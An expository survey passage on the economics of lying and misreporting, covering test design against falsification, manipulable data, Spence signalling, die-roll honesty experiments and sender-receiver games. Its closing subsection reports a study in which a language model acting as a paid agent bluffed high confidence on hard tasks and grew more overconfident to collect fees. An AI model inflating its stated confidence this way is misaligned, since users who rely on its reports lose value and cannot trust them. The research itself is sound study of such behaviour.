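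Lacker and Weinberg thought that the revelation principle didn't apply to their problem, but Crocker and Morgan showed that it does. As Crocker and Slemrod explain, the mistake was to treat the claim as the only message. One can imagine the claimant first telling the insurer her true loss in confidence, after which the contract assigns her a payment and an official claim to file. Her first message is truthful even though the official claim is inflated. This scheme is a device for calculating the best contract, and nobody has to run it in practice.

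### Tests that people can fake

A regulator who can only pass or fail applicants has fewer tools than an insurer. Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Test Design under Falsification* (2022) studies how to design an approval test when applicants can tamper with what it measures, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. The best test sets a higher standard than the one the regulator cares about, and relies on applicants who meet the real standard to falsify their results to reach it. It also gives applicants below the real standard some chance of approval, to discourage them from falsifying.

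A version of the earlier example shows why this can help. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 per unit of overstatement and the receiver wants projects with q of at least 0.5. A sender would overstate by up to 0.67 to get approval, so no bar keeps out everyone below 0.5. If the receiver approves only claims of certainty, everyone from 0.33 up makes one. Now suppose he also approves claims between 0.33 and 0.5 with a probability that rises from 0 to 1/4 across that range. A sender with q = 0.4 could claim certainty and gain 0.1 after a penalty of 0.9, or tell the truth and be approved 10 percent of the time. Her expected gain is the same either way, and a tiny increase in the probability makes her prefer honesty. The receiver then approves her project about 10 percent of the time instead of always. Senders above 0.5 still claim certainty, because he refuses all claims between 0.5 and 1. If all values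 of q are equally likely, his loss from bad approvals falls from 0.0139 to 0.0012.

The stricter standard makes sense only if applicants are faking. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, compare faking with real improvement for an applicant who must satisfy two criteria, such as a bank with minimum liquidity and leverage ratios. The examiner's first priority is never to pass anyone unqualified. If applicants fake, he should make the tests stricter than his real criteria and give them one after the other in a known order. Testing in sequence makes faking easier, since a bank can buy liquid assets for the first test and sell them before the second. But the strict tests still keep out the unqualified, and easier faking helps more qualified applicants pass. If applicants improve instead, he should test for his real criteria and give both tests at once, because anyone who passes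 is then qualified.

Sometimes the examiner has to prevent faking altogether. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an employer keeps a worker on probation and learns about him only if a bad worker behaves differently from a good one. If the tests are too demanding, the bad worker copies the good one and she learns nothing, so she has to use less demanding tests and wait longer. An employer who can't commit stops testing once she is sure enough, but one who can commit may keep withholding a permanent job even when she is nearly certain that the worker is good. This delay serves the same purpose as refusing the honest sender at 0.65.

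### When some people inflate more than others

A receiver can easily correct for inflation when he knows how large it is. The insurer subtracts a fixed sum and the approver raises his bar by 1/√λ, but both corrections rely on every sender having the same λ. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), study a decision-maker who faces people with different abilities to game the data. He can't tell whether a high number reflects a good applicant or a skilled manipulator, and the more weight he gives the number, the more manipulation it contains.

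Here is a small example of the kind they study. Each applicant has a true quality, and the receiver wants his rating to match it. He gives weight w to the reported number, and an applicant inflates her number by w times her gaming ability. Quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. After he corrects for average inflation, his average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is information he ignores, and the second is gaming that gets through.

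| Weight on the reported number | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1 |
| 0.59 (best fixed rule) | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (equilibrium without commitment) | 0.318 |
| 1 (take differences at face value) | 1 |

A receiver who can commit to a weight in advance should set it below 0.68, the weight he would settle on without commitment. At 0.68, the weight is right for the amount of gaming it provokes. With a lower weight, he has to accept making too little use of the data, but the numbers he receives are more reliable. That will tempt him to raise the weight to 0.74, which would bring the gaming back.

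### Costly acts that are not claims

In Spence's 1973 model of education, which opened this literature, nobody says anything false. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 1/2 and anyone else 1, and in the simplest version it does not make workers more productive. If employers pay 2 to workers with at least one unit and 1 to everyone else, less able workers gain nothing by studying, while able workers study and keep 1.5 after the cost of their education.

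Like the claim of 0.7, that one unit of education is the point where imitation costs exactly what it earns. Under a misreporting penalty, a sender with q = 0.8 can meet the threshold at no cost by telling the truth. Education, by contrast, is costly for every able worker, and the employer has no inflation to subtract. Education might also make the worker more productive, in which case it resembles the real improvement in Qiu and Shan's model.

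Employers in Spence's model don't commit to a rule, and any education requirement from one to two units can persist as long as they expect it to separate the two groups of workers. At two units, able workers spend their whole wage gain on education. If employers committed in advance to requiring one unit, they would separate the groups just as well and halve that spending.

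## Laboratory evidence: what people give up to avoid lying

The penalties so far came from a scoring contract, an auditor, or customers who lose trust. Economists have also run experiments without any of these, in which a person can earn money by making a false report, nobody can prove that she lied, and there is no receiver to persuade. If she tells the truth anyway, the money she gives up measures how much she wants to avoid lying.

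Many of these experiments copy the design in *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). At the end of other experiments in Zurich, students were asked to roll a die in private, remember the first result and enter it on a computer. They received the number they entered in Swiss francs, each worth about $0.80, except that a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told the students to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing on the desk didn't reveal the first result.

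A fair die produces each payment one time in six, so any departure from equal shares in a large group must come from chance or false reports, although nobody can tell whether a particular student lied.

| Payment reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest (%) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| First-time participants, 389 students (%) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
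| Second time, 111 students (%) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| What 41 newcomers expected others to report (%) | 9.3 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 28.2 |

### From shares to liars

Among the first-time participants, 4s and 5s made up 62 percent of reports instead of the expected 33, so at least about 29 percent of the reports were false. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi use the reports of 0 to estimate how many people are honest whatever they roll. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 0, so people who reported 0 presumably rolled a 6. About 16.7 percent of participants should have rolled a 6, but only 6.4 percent reported a 0, which puts the honest share at 6 × 6.4, or about 39 percent. A similar calculation for the 5s gives at most 22 percent who always claim the maximum. The remaining two-fifths lie after some rolls, or lie without claiming the maximum.

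These estimates are imprecise. Only 25 students reported a 0, so chance alone could put the honest share anywhere between about 24 and 53 percent. If everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, 48 percent of the students who claimed a 5 were telling the truth, but the data don't show which ones.

Among the 111 students who took part twice, the share reporting a 4 or 5 rose from 52 percent the first time to 77 percent the second. The first reports of the 25 students who reported 3 or less the second time were spread almost evenly, as honest reports would be. Scaling up the 25 to include honest students who rolled a 4 or 5 the second time suggests that about a third of the group was honest both times.

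The Zurich students were more dishonest than most. They reported 3.52 francs on average. Honest reports would have averaged 2.50 francs and maximal lies 5, so the students took 41 percent of the possible gain from lying. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people take only about a quarter of the possible gain.

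### Testing the squared cost

Suppose a student whose roll is worth t francs reports m francs and feels discomfort as bad as losing λ(m − t)² francs. If she could report any amount, she would overstate her roll by 1/(2λ) francs, so every student with a finite λ would lie at least a little. A student with λ = 10 would claim an extra 5 centimes.

With a die, the smallest possible lie gains one franc and costs λ, so anyone with λ above 1 reports honestly. The large share of people who report honestly is therefore not evidence against a squared cost, although people often cite it that way.

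The share of students who reported a 4 is evidence against the quadratic penalty. Under that penalty, a student with λ between 1/3 and 1 adds one franc to whatever she rolled, one with λ between 1/5 and 1/3 adds two, and so on, up to the maximum report of 5. Each student would then report a 4 after at most one of the six possible rolls. For example, someone who turns a 3 into a 4 would also turn a 4 into a 5. The expected share of 4s is therefore at most 16.7 percent, whatever the mixture of λs. The actual share was 27.2 percent, more than five standard errors higher.

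The squared cost fits well up to three francs. Multiplying each share by six gives the proportion of students who add at most that many francs. By this calculation, 39 percent add nothing, 43 percent add at most one, 69 percent at most two and 76 percent at most three. The same calculation for four francs gives 163 percent, which is impossible for a proportion.

Two simpler costs can't explain lies that stop short of 5. If every lie costs the same fixed amount, a student either tells the truth or claims a 5, and she lies only when her roll is low enough to make it worthwhile. The shares then rise from 0 to 3, as they do with the squared cost, so that pattern doesn't distinguish the two. If the cost is proportional to the distance between the roll and the report, she either always tells the truth or always claims a 5, and the shares from 0 to 4 should be equal.

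Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi point out that the 4s are easier to explain if people judge a lie by how much luck it claims. A student who rolled 1 franc's worth did at least as well as she would have in five rolls out of six. If she claims 3, she says she had a result that good in only three rolls out of six. The relative lie is the fall in that proportion, 2/6, divided by the 5/6 she started from, or 2/5. In general it is

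relative lie = (m − t) / (6 − t)

Raising a 3 to a 4 is then a lie of 1/3, while raising a 4 to a 5 is a lie of 1/2. Suppose lying costs 4.5 francs times the square of the relative lie. Turning a 4 into a 5 gains 1 franc and costs 1.125 francs, so a student who rolled a 4 reports it honestly. Turning a 3 into a 4 also gains 1 franc but costs only 0.5, so a student who rolled a 3 lies. A student with this cost reports a 4 after every roll except a 5.

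| Cost of a lie | What one person does | Largest possible share of 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Tells the truth or claims 5, depending on the roll | 16.7% |
| Proportional to distance | Always tells the truth or always claims 5 | 16.7% |
| Squared distance | Adds the same amount to every roll, up to 5 | 16.7% |
| Squared relative lie | Can report 4 after any roll below 5 | 83.3% |

The 4s are therefore evidence against measuring a lie by its distance in francs. They are consistent with a quadratic penalty on the relative lie but don't confirm it, since other convex functions also allow many 4s. The psychological meaning of the relative measure is not obvious until one considers why reporting a 5 should be worse than reporting a 4. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people dislike looking like liars, and that the higher number looks more suspicious.

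### What happens when the lie pays more

Another test is to change the stakes. If the penalty for lying is λ per squared step on the die, tripling the money per step should triple the size of a student's lie. If it is λ per squared franc, she should claim the same extra sum as before, which now takes a third as many steps. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments for 80 students and kept the usual ones for 79 others in the same sessions. The average report was 3.3 steps with high stakes and 3.5 with low ones, far from either prediction.

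An older experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely seems to support the second version only partly. Participants solved puzzles, marked their own work and received a fixed sum for each puzzle they said they had solved. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) reports that there was limited cheating at 10 or 50 cents a puzzle and none at $2.50 or $5, which Mazar and colleagues took as a sign of a convex cost. A cost that rises with the square of the money overclaimed implies fewer false puzzles at higher pay. Someone who overclaims by $2 in total would falsely claim four puzzles at 50 cents each and less than one at $2.50. The same person would falsely claim 20 puzzles at 10 cents each, which was the whole test, but nobody in that study claimed to have solved every puzzle.

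Kajackaite and Gneezy suspected that higher stakes also make people more afraid of exposure. They ran two games with students in San Diego, offering prizes of $1, $5, $20 or $50, with 75 participants for each combination of game and prize. In the cheating game, a participant rolled a die in private and won if she reported a 5. In the mind game, she thought of a number before rolling and won if she reported that the roll matched it. Participants might worry that a hidden camera would expose a lie in the cheating game, but a camera couldn't record the number they thought of in the mind game.

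People lied more in the mind game at every sum. They also lied more as the sum rose, while in the cheating game the stakes made no difference. Kajackaite and Gneezy's explanation is that a person lies when

gain − intrinsic cost of lying − fear of exposure > 0

and that fear rises with the stakes fast enough to cancel the extra gain in the cheating game. The mind game removes the fear. If a share y of participants report a match, the share of potential liars who lied is (y − 1/6) × 6/5, because one person in six has a genuine match and no reason to lie. Each sum then shows how many people have an intrinsic cost below it.

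The contrast between the games is more convincing than the flat result alone. Kajackaite and Gneezy chose groups of 75 to detect whether people lied at all. Comparing two such groups would detect a rise in winning reports from 30 to 40 percent only about a quarter of the time. Still, an earlier version of *Preferences for Truth-Telling* also found almost no increase in the average report in pooled data when stakes rose 500-fold.

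Explicit permission to lie has an effect similar to that of the mind game. In an experiment by Gibson and colleagues, which Kajackaite and Gneezy describe, participants played chief executives reporting their company's earnings. The experimenters told them that a false report was legal and varied the payment for a truthful one. The share of participants who lied rose from 18 to 79 percent as lying became more profitable. Each participant faced all the payments in turn, which may have drawn attention to how they differed.

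These yes-or-no games show that people differ greatly in how costly they find a given lie, and that the apparent cost includes some fear of being found out, even where the experimenters tried to rule that out. The games can't show whether the cost rises with the square of the lie's size, because each allows only one lie.

### The wish to look honest

Someone who wants to seem honest has to think about what others will infer from her report. In the Zurich data, at most 48 percent of the reported 5s were genuine, compared with at most 61 percent (16.7/27.2) of the 4s. Reporting a 4 instead of a 5 therefore costs 1 franc but makes the report somewhat more credible. This difference in credibility seems larger to people who haven't played before. The 41 newcomers whom Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi paid to guess the results expected 16.8 percent of reports to be 4s, almost exactly the share that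 honest reporting would produce, so they saw little reason to doubt a 4.

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg turn this into a model, in a paper that borrows its title. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise*, assume that a person's discomfort is proportional to the amount by which others perceive her to be cheating. Take λ as the cost per franc of perceived cheating. A report of 0 arouses no suspicion and pays nothing. If people are willing to make every possible report, each must leave them equally well off, so

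m − λ × (average overstatement behind m) = 0

The average overstatement behind a claim of m is therefore m/λ. In Zurich the average claim was 3.52 and the average overstatement was 1.02, which would put λ at about 3.5 and the average overstatement behind a claim of 5 at 1.45 francs. The penalty here is the inflation that a knowledgeable audience would estimate, whereas in the budget example the receiver subtracted the sender's inflation without penalizing her further.

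In the model, a student who really rolled a 5 arouses the same suspicion as a liar who claims one, so she is no better off than if she had rolled a 6. The model needs at least some people who care about the truth itself.

The best evidence on the desire to appear honest comes from experiments that vary what the experimenter can see. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) had participants draw a random number and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. In one version, the experimenter could later check the draw. The most common lie was the maximum, but more people told partial lies when the experimenter couldn't check. A lying cost that depends only on the distance between the report and the truth doesn't explain that difference. The desire to appear honest could explain it, because an experimenter who can see the draw will recognize a small lie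 as easily as a large one.

The fact that many people report the maximum is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cannot report anything higher. If the cost of a lie rose with the square of its size, and the mix of people were the one implied by the Zurich reports from 0 to 3, more than half of all lies would also be claims of a 5.

Gneezy and colleagues also found more partial lying when the highest outcome was rarer. Suppose a fifth of the people who draw a lower number claim the top one. If one draw in ten is the top number, 36 percent of the people who claim it are telling the truth. If one in a hundred is, fewer than 5 percent are. The gain from the lie and its distance from the truth are the same in both cases, but claiming the top number is hardly credible when it is that rare, so a liar who wants to appear honest will claim a lower one.

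*Observability and lying* separately varied how observable the random draw was and how anonymous the reports were. It found less cheating when the draw was more observable, but no change in the average report when reports were more anonymous. Anonymity also made little difference in the Zurich experiment. In one treatment, 137 students took their winnings from an envelope and dropped the rest, sealed, into a box, so that nobody could link a report to a person. Their reports hardly differed from those of 140 students whose envelopes the experimenters could trace, and 24 percent still claimed a 4.

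People who limit their lies even when no one can identify them may want to seem honest to themselves. Alternatively, the surplus of 4s may have little to do with lying. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave 34 other students no die and let them choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs. Four of them took 4 francs and one took 1. So about 12 percent took 4 francs when no lie was involved, close to the 10.6 percentage points by which 4s exceeded the honest share in the main experiment. With 34 students, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 27 percent, so a wish to avoid greed might explain all of the surplus or very little of it.

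Abeler and colleagues compared a wide range of such explanations and ran new experiments to test predictions on which they differ. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports had little effect, which is evidence against explanations based on conformity. Letting the experimenter see the true draw reduced lying. They conclude that the main motives are a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest.

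### Different people, different tasks

Estimates of λ from students in a laboratory may not apply to other people, or even to the same students outside it. Abeler, Becker and Falk telephoned a representative sample of Germans at home and gave them a strong financial reason to misreport a random outcome that no one else could see. The reports closely matched the distribution that honest reporting would produce. Because the study differed from laboratory experiments in its sample, its setting and its use of the phone, it isn't clear which difference made the participants so truthful.

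How much people lie also depends on the task. In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled 565 experiments with 44,050 choices and found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field. About as many people lied in die-roll tasks as in puzzle tasks like Mazar's, but the die-rollers lied by considerably more. If each person had a single cost curve for lying, the size of their lies should not depend so much on whether they were reporting luck or skill. Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty, so the averages may be inaccurate.

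A person's honesty can change. In *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (2025), Abeler, Falk and Kosse report a trial that gave randomly chosen children a mentor for a year. Years after the programme ended, those children were more honest than the ones without a mentor.

The amounts are also small. The Zurich students could gain at most 5 francs, or 15 with high stakes, and the San Diego students $50. A seller who makes an inflated claim thousands of times has far more to gain, and may have colleagues or a company culture that make lying easier.

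The hardest step is extending the evidence from these reports to claims about probabilities. A student who says she rolled a 5 has either told the truth or lied. She can't report "5 with probability 1/2" or follow a rule of lying about one bad roll in three. She makes only one report, so a miscalibration penalty like Guo and Shmaya's could not be calculated.

*Honest Lies* comes closer. Its participants assigned probabilities to the outcomes of a die roll, then rolled the die and reported the result themselves. A proper scoring rule paid them for accuracy, so anyone could have earned a perfect score by predicting one number with certainty and then reporting it. Participants rarely did this, although many lied about the roll. About 95 percent were willing to give up money to appear honest, while only 44 percent showed an intrinsic preference for honesty. Once participants had established an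 honest appearance, they cheated as much as they could.

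## Laboratory evidence: senders and receivers

The students who rolled dice for money had nobody to persuade, but in a sender-receiver experiment a lie pays only if another participant believes it, and believing it usually costs him money. A sender might tell the truth because she dislikes lying, because she doesn't want to hurt the receiver, or because she expects him to disbelieve a lie.

### Do people weigh the harm?

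Gneezy (2005), in *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, showed each sender two ways of dividing money between her and a receiver. Option A always paid the receiver more, and option B always paid the sender more. The receiver, who saw no amounts, picked an option after the sender told him which would earn him more. The sender could therefore profit by falsely naming B.

Some senders might recommend A out of generosity, so Gneezy also ran a version without messages, in which one person chose an option. Receivers had followed the message about 80 percent of the time, so he carried out these choices with 80 percent probability.

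| What B does, compared with A | Senders who lied to get B | Choosers who took B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gains $1, receiver loses $1 | 36% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Sender gains $1, receiver loses $10 | 17% | 42% | 0.40 |
| Sender gains $10, receiver loses $10 | 52% | 91% | 0.57 |

The lie and the sender's gain from it are the same in the first two rows, so a cost that depends only on the distance between the claim and the truth predicts the same amount of lying in both, whatever the shape of that cost. But senders lied half as often in the row where the lie did more harm.

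But people also took B less often in the second row when no lie was involved. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, suggest that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome that lying brings. The ratio in the last column would then be the share of people willing to lie, so it should be the same in every row. It is lower in the second row, but Hurkens and Kartik find Gneezy's data consistent with their hypothesis, and their own new experiments didn't reject it either. This doesn't confirm the hypothesis, since tests on small samples often fail to reject false ones.

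If they are right, each person's λ is either about zero or too high for $10 to overcome. Among people who wanted B, about 45 percent refused to lie for $1 and 43 percent refused for $10. If λ varied smoothly across people, fewer would have refused at $10, as in the mind game of the previous section, where people lied more as the prize rose.

With a population like this, in which 45 percent of platforms never lied and the rest recommended everything, customers would not buy. They would be in the same position as under an honest rule that binds 45 percent of the time, and they buy only if the rule binds at least two-thirds of the time.

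Guilt is another possible explanation. In Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, a sender suffers in proportion to how far the receiver's earnings fall short of what she thinks he expected. Suppose she thinks he expected $10. In the first row, lying cuts his earnings from $6 to $5 and adds $1 to the shortfall. In the other two rows, it cuts them from $15 to $5 and adds $5. She lies if her guilt per dollar of shortfall is below 1 in the first row, 0.2 in the second and 2 in the third, so lying should be most common in the third row and least common in the second, as Gneezy found.

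Guilt of this kind is a deception cost, because it depends on what the receiver expects and not on the words. It also explains why people lie readily in some settings. Battigalli and colleagues cite a poker professional who never lies outside poker but will misdescribe the hand he has just played. His opponents expect that, so he lets nobody down. Guilt alone does not explain why people took B more often when they could do so without a message. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that some senders also dislike lying itself.

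Some true messages may be attempts to deceive. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes "sophisticated deception", in which a sender tells the truth because she expects the receiver to do the opposite. In Gneezy's game, about 20 percent of senders expected that. If nobody minded lying and these senders reversed their messages, the lying rates in the three rows would have been about 60, 45 and 75 percent. The actual rates were at least 23 points lower in every row, so sophisticated deception explains only part of the honesty.

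*Do Liars Believe?* argues that researchers cannot tell lying aversion, generosity and guilt apart without measuring senders' beliefs and their concern for others. *Deceptive Communication* found that senders would rather evade the truth than lie directly, especially when they could evade it with a partial truth. This favours a cost attached to the words, because a sender who cared only about the belief she created would have less reason to prefer evasion. In Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), senders misled receivers even when the two sides' interests were aligned, apparently to stop receivers from earning more than they did.

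### More honesty than cheap talk allows

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tests a version of the budget example. The sender sees a state s, which is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sends a message. The receiver then picks an action a from 1 to 9. The receiver earns 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points and the sender earns 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4, so the sender wants an action d higher than the receiver does. In theory, the sender can reveal the state exactly if d is at most 1 and can reveal nothing if d is above 2.5.

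Cai and Wang used values of d from 0.5 to 4. Senders revealed less as d rose, as the theory predicts, and average earnings were close to the predicted ones. But messages still carried information at d = 4, when they should have carried none. If they had been uninformative, the average state behind the message "5" would have been 5. It was 3.25:

| True state when the message was "5" | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
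|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases (%) | 43.75 | 16.25 | 28.75 | 6.25 | 5 |

Given these shares, the receiver's best action is 3, which earns him about 10 points more on average than ignoring the message and choosing 5.

Lying costs would explain this, because a sender in a low state who dislikes telling large lies won't claim a 9. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could talk for free, burn money to show that they were serious, or do both. They preferred free talk until their interests diverged too far from the receivers', and Kartik's lying-cost model fitted their behaviour best.

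A single λ doesn't fit the table, though. If every sender faced the same cost, they would all overstate by about the same amount, and the message "5" would come mostly from one state. Instead, the largest groups are senders who added 4 and senders who told the truth.

Cai and Wang explain these two groups by how far people think ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders expect to be believed and claim exactly the action they want, which for state 1 is 1 + 4 = 5. Slightly more sophisticated receivers subtract 4 from the claim. Cai and Wang could classify about 75 percent of their subjects as types of this kind. But the lying-cost model of the budget example makes the same prediction for a sender with λ = 1, who overstates by b/λ = b. We therefore can't tell from the table alone whether a sender who added 4 was holding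 back because of a cost or had not thought any further.

Later experiments suggest that senders tell the truth both to follow a norm and for strategic reasons. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, in *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, let receivers pay to punish senders who had lied to them. The people who paid to punish were also the ones who told the truth more often than the theory predicts, which suggests they were following a norm. By contrast, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful messages were the sender's best response to her own beliefs about the receiver. A researcher who attributed all of that honesty to lying costs would overestimate λ.

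Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. Whether overcommunication lasts is less clear. Cai and Wang saw no trend over 31 rounds, but when Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders compete for one receiver, exaggeration grew over time. This growth is consistent with a lying-cost model while receivers are learning how much to subtract from claims, but it should stop once claims reach the equilibrium inflation.

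### An announced rule that may not bind

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) studies partial commitment in the laboratory. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 if he guesses its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The receiver initially believes the ball is red with probability 1/3, and this must rise to at least 1/2 for him to guess red.

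The sender first announces a rule for how often she will send "red", "blue" or no message for each colour of ball. She then sees the ball and can revise the rule for that colour. The message comes from the announced rule with probability χ (ρ in the paper) and from her revision otherwise. The receiver sees the announced rule and the message but not the revision.

In half of the sessions, senders could send any message. In the other half, they could only name the true colour or stay silent. Fréchette and colleagues note in a 2018 draft that the first arrangement can represent a very low cost of lying and the second a very high one. They used χ = 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in each arrangement, with 384 students at New York University. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

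When lies are possible and χ is 0.2, the receiver should ignore "red", because the sender will probably have revised her rule to say it whatever the ball. At χ = 1 she should announce a rule that says "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. At χ = 0.8 her announced rule should say "red" for only 3/8 of the blue balls. With probability 0.2 she will revise it and say "red" for all of them, so overall she says "red" for 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 1/2 of the blue balls, and the receiver is again just willing to guess red.

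When lies are impossible, commitment should have the opposite effect. A sender who sees a red ball will show it, so at low χ the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue. With enough commitment, she can announce that she will stay silent about red balls, and then also stay silent about some of the blue ones so that the receiver can't tell them apart.

Fréchette and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who uses Bayes' rule correctly. The figures come from the paper's 2019 version.

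| | χ = 0.2 | χ = 0.8 | χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies possible, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lies possible, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Lies impossible, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lies impossible, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment raised the amount of information in one case and lowered it in the other, as predicted, but the changes were smaller than expected. Senders also cheated when they could. When lies were possible and χ was 0.8, their announced rules scored 0.43 on average and their private revisions 0.02. Most senders who saw a blue ball called it red.

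That is much less restraint than Gneezy found. Only about 9 percent of the choices in this treatment suggested even a mild dislike of lying. Less guilt could explain the difference, because the receivers knew that the sender wanted them to guess red and could expect her to lie, whereas Gneezy's receivers knew nothing about the sender's interests. Practice could also explain it, since the students had played 15 rounds before the ones analysed. Some honesty remained, since at χ = 0.2 a receiver who used Bayes' rule would have had an average belief in red of 0.41 when the ball was red and 0.30 when it was blue, while the theory predicts no difference.

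The largest departure from the theory is at χ = 1, where messages should be equally informative whether or not senders can lie, but score 0.34 when they can and 0.77 when they can't. A dislike of lying can't explain this, because it would raise the lower score above the predicted 0.50. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders are "commitment blind" and announce the rule they would follow if nothing bound them. When these senders can lie, they announce "red" for every ball, which tells the receiver nothing. When they can't, they reveal every ball. At χ = 0.8, about 30 percent of choices fitted this description when senders could lie and 33 percent when they couldn't. Combined with random errors by both sides, this mistake reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap between the two scores at χ = 1.

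Receivers also departed from the theory. Most guessed red once their belief passed a personal threshold, which was often not 1/2. Fréchette and colleagues report that in two other persuasion experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, receivers with a belief of exactly 1/2 did what the sender wanted only about half the time. Nearly every payoff in the theory sections depends on the assumption that an indifferent customer buys as often as the equilibrium requires. If customers bought only half of the 50 products that the platform recommends under its binding rule, the platform would earn 1/4, the same as from full disclosure. Against the actual receivers in the urn experiment, the best rule was more honest than the theory's and would have scored 0.60 instead of 0.50.

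### Charging for the lie

*Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication* (Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, 2017) studies sanctions for lying in a sender-receiver game, which are closer to a cost of misreporting than the probability that a rule binds. Sanctions promoted truth-telling, but senders could also credibly pretend not to know the truth.

None of these experiments charges a sender more for a larger misstatement, the assumption most of the theory depends on. The urn experiment could be adapted to test it by letting the sender claim any probability that the ball is red, with no announced rule, and charging her for miscalibration. As in the platform example, if λ is 4 times her $2 prize and the true probability is 50 percent, she should claim about 71 percent under a squared charge and exactly 50 percent under a proportional one. Receivers who hold out for better odds would raise both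 figures, but only the squared charge should produce a gap between the claim and the truth.

### Reputation as the only restraint

The sender in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) is an AI agent that faces no fines or binding rules. A user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee that is less of a burden than that effort to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategically maximises its fees. She learns how it performed only if she delegates.

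There are two rounds, and the agent puts weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second. Suppose that the user delegates only after a high report, that the agent's chance of success on a hard task is p, and that a failure would lose it the second fee. Bluffing on a hard task then pays if

δ > (1 − δ)(1 − p)

In the experiment the two sides are equal at δ = 0.46, which corresponds to a p of about 0.15.

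If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, a strategic agent always bluffs. If one failure would destroy the user's trust and δ is below the threshold, it bluffs some of the time. It never reports honestly throughout, because a user who expected honesty would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff safely. As in the model by Mathevet and colleagues, the agent lies more when its reputation is better, and misstatements do not vary in size.

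Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task. They varied the weight δ and the user's beliefs about the agent across 100 situations. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks, which it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of easy ones. In situations where always bluffing is the only equilibrium, it bluffed 72 percent of the time.

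Arghal and colleagues also asked the model what it expected to earn from each report. When the two amounts differed, it chose the more profitable report 95 percent of the time, but the amounts it expected were too low. Its answers implied a 68 percent chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to. In cases where the agent was sure to get the second fee, the model put that fee at less than half its value. As far as these answers can be trusted, the model held back because it underestimated how much the user trusted it, rather than because of the lying cost that the reports alone might suggest.

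A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model state any level of confidence. Outside the game, the model was already overconfident, claiming 82.2 percent confidence on average but answering only 72.6 percent of questions correctly. The game doubled that gap from 9.6 to 19.2 points.

If claims were inflated by a constant amount, a user could subtract it, as the receiver does in the budget example. But the claims also became less informative in the game. The average claim was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher within it. Among answers with a claim of at least 90 percent, accuracy fell from 86.8 to 74.0 percent. Claims also become less informative in the budget example when there is a highest possible claim.

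Arghal and colleagues estimated how much the bluffing harms users by combining the model's reporting rates from the first experiment with computed user choices, so the welfare figures involve no human decisions. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would gain from delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71 percent comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs would still lose about 48 percent of the gains.

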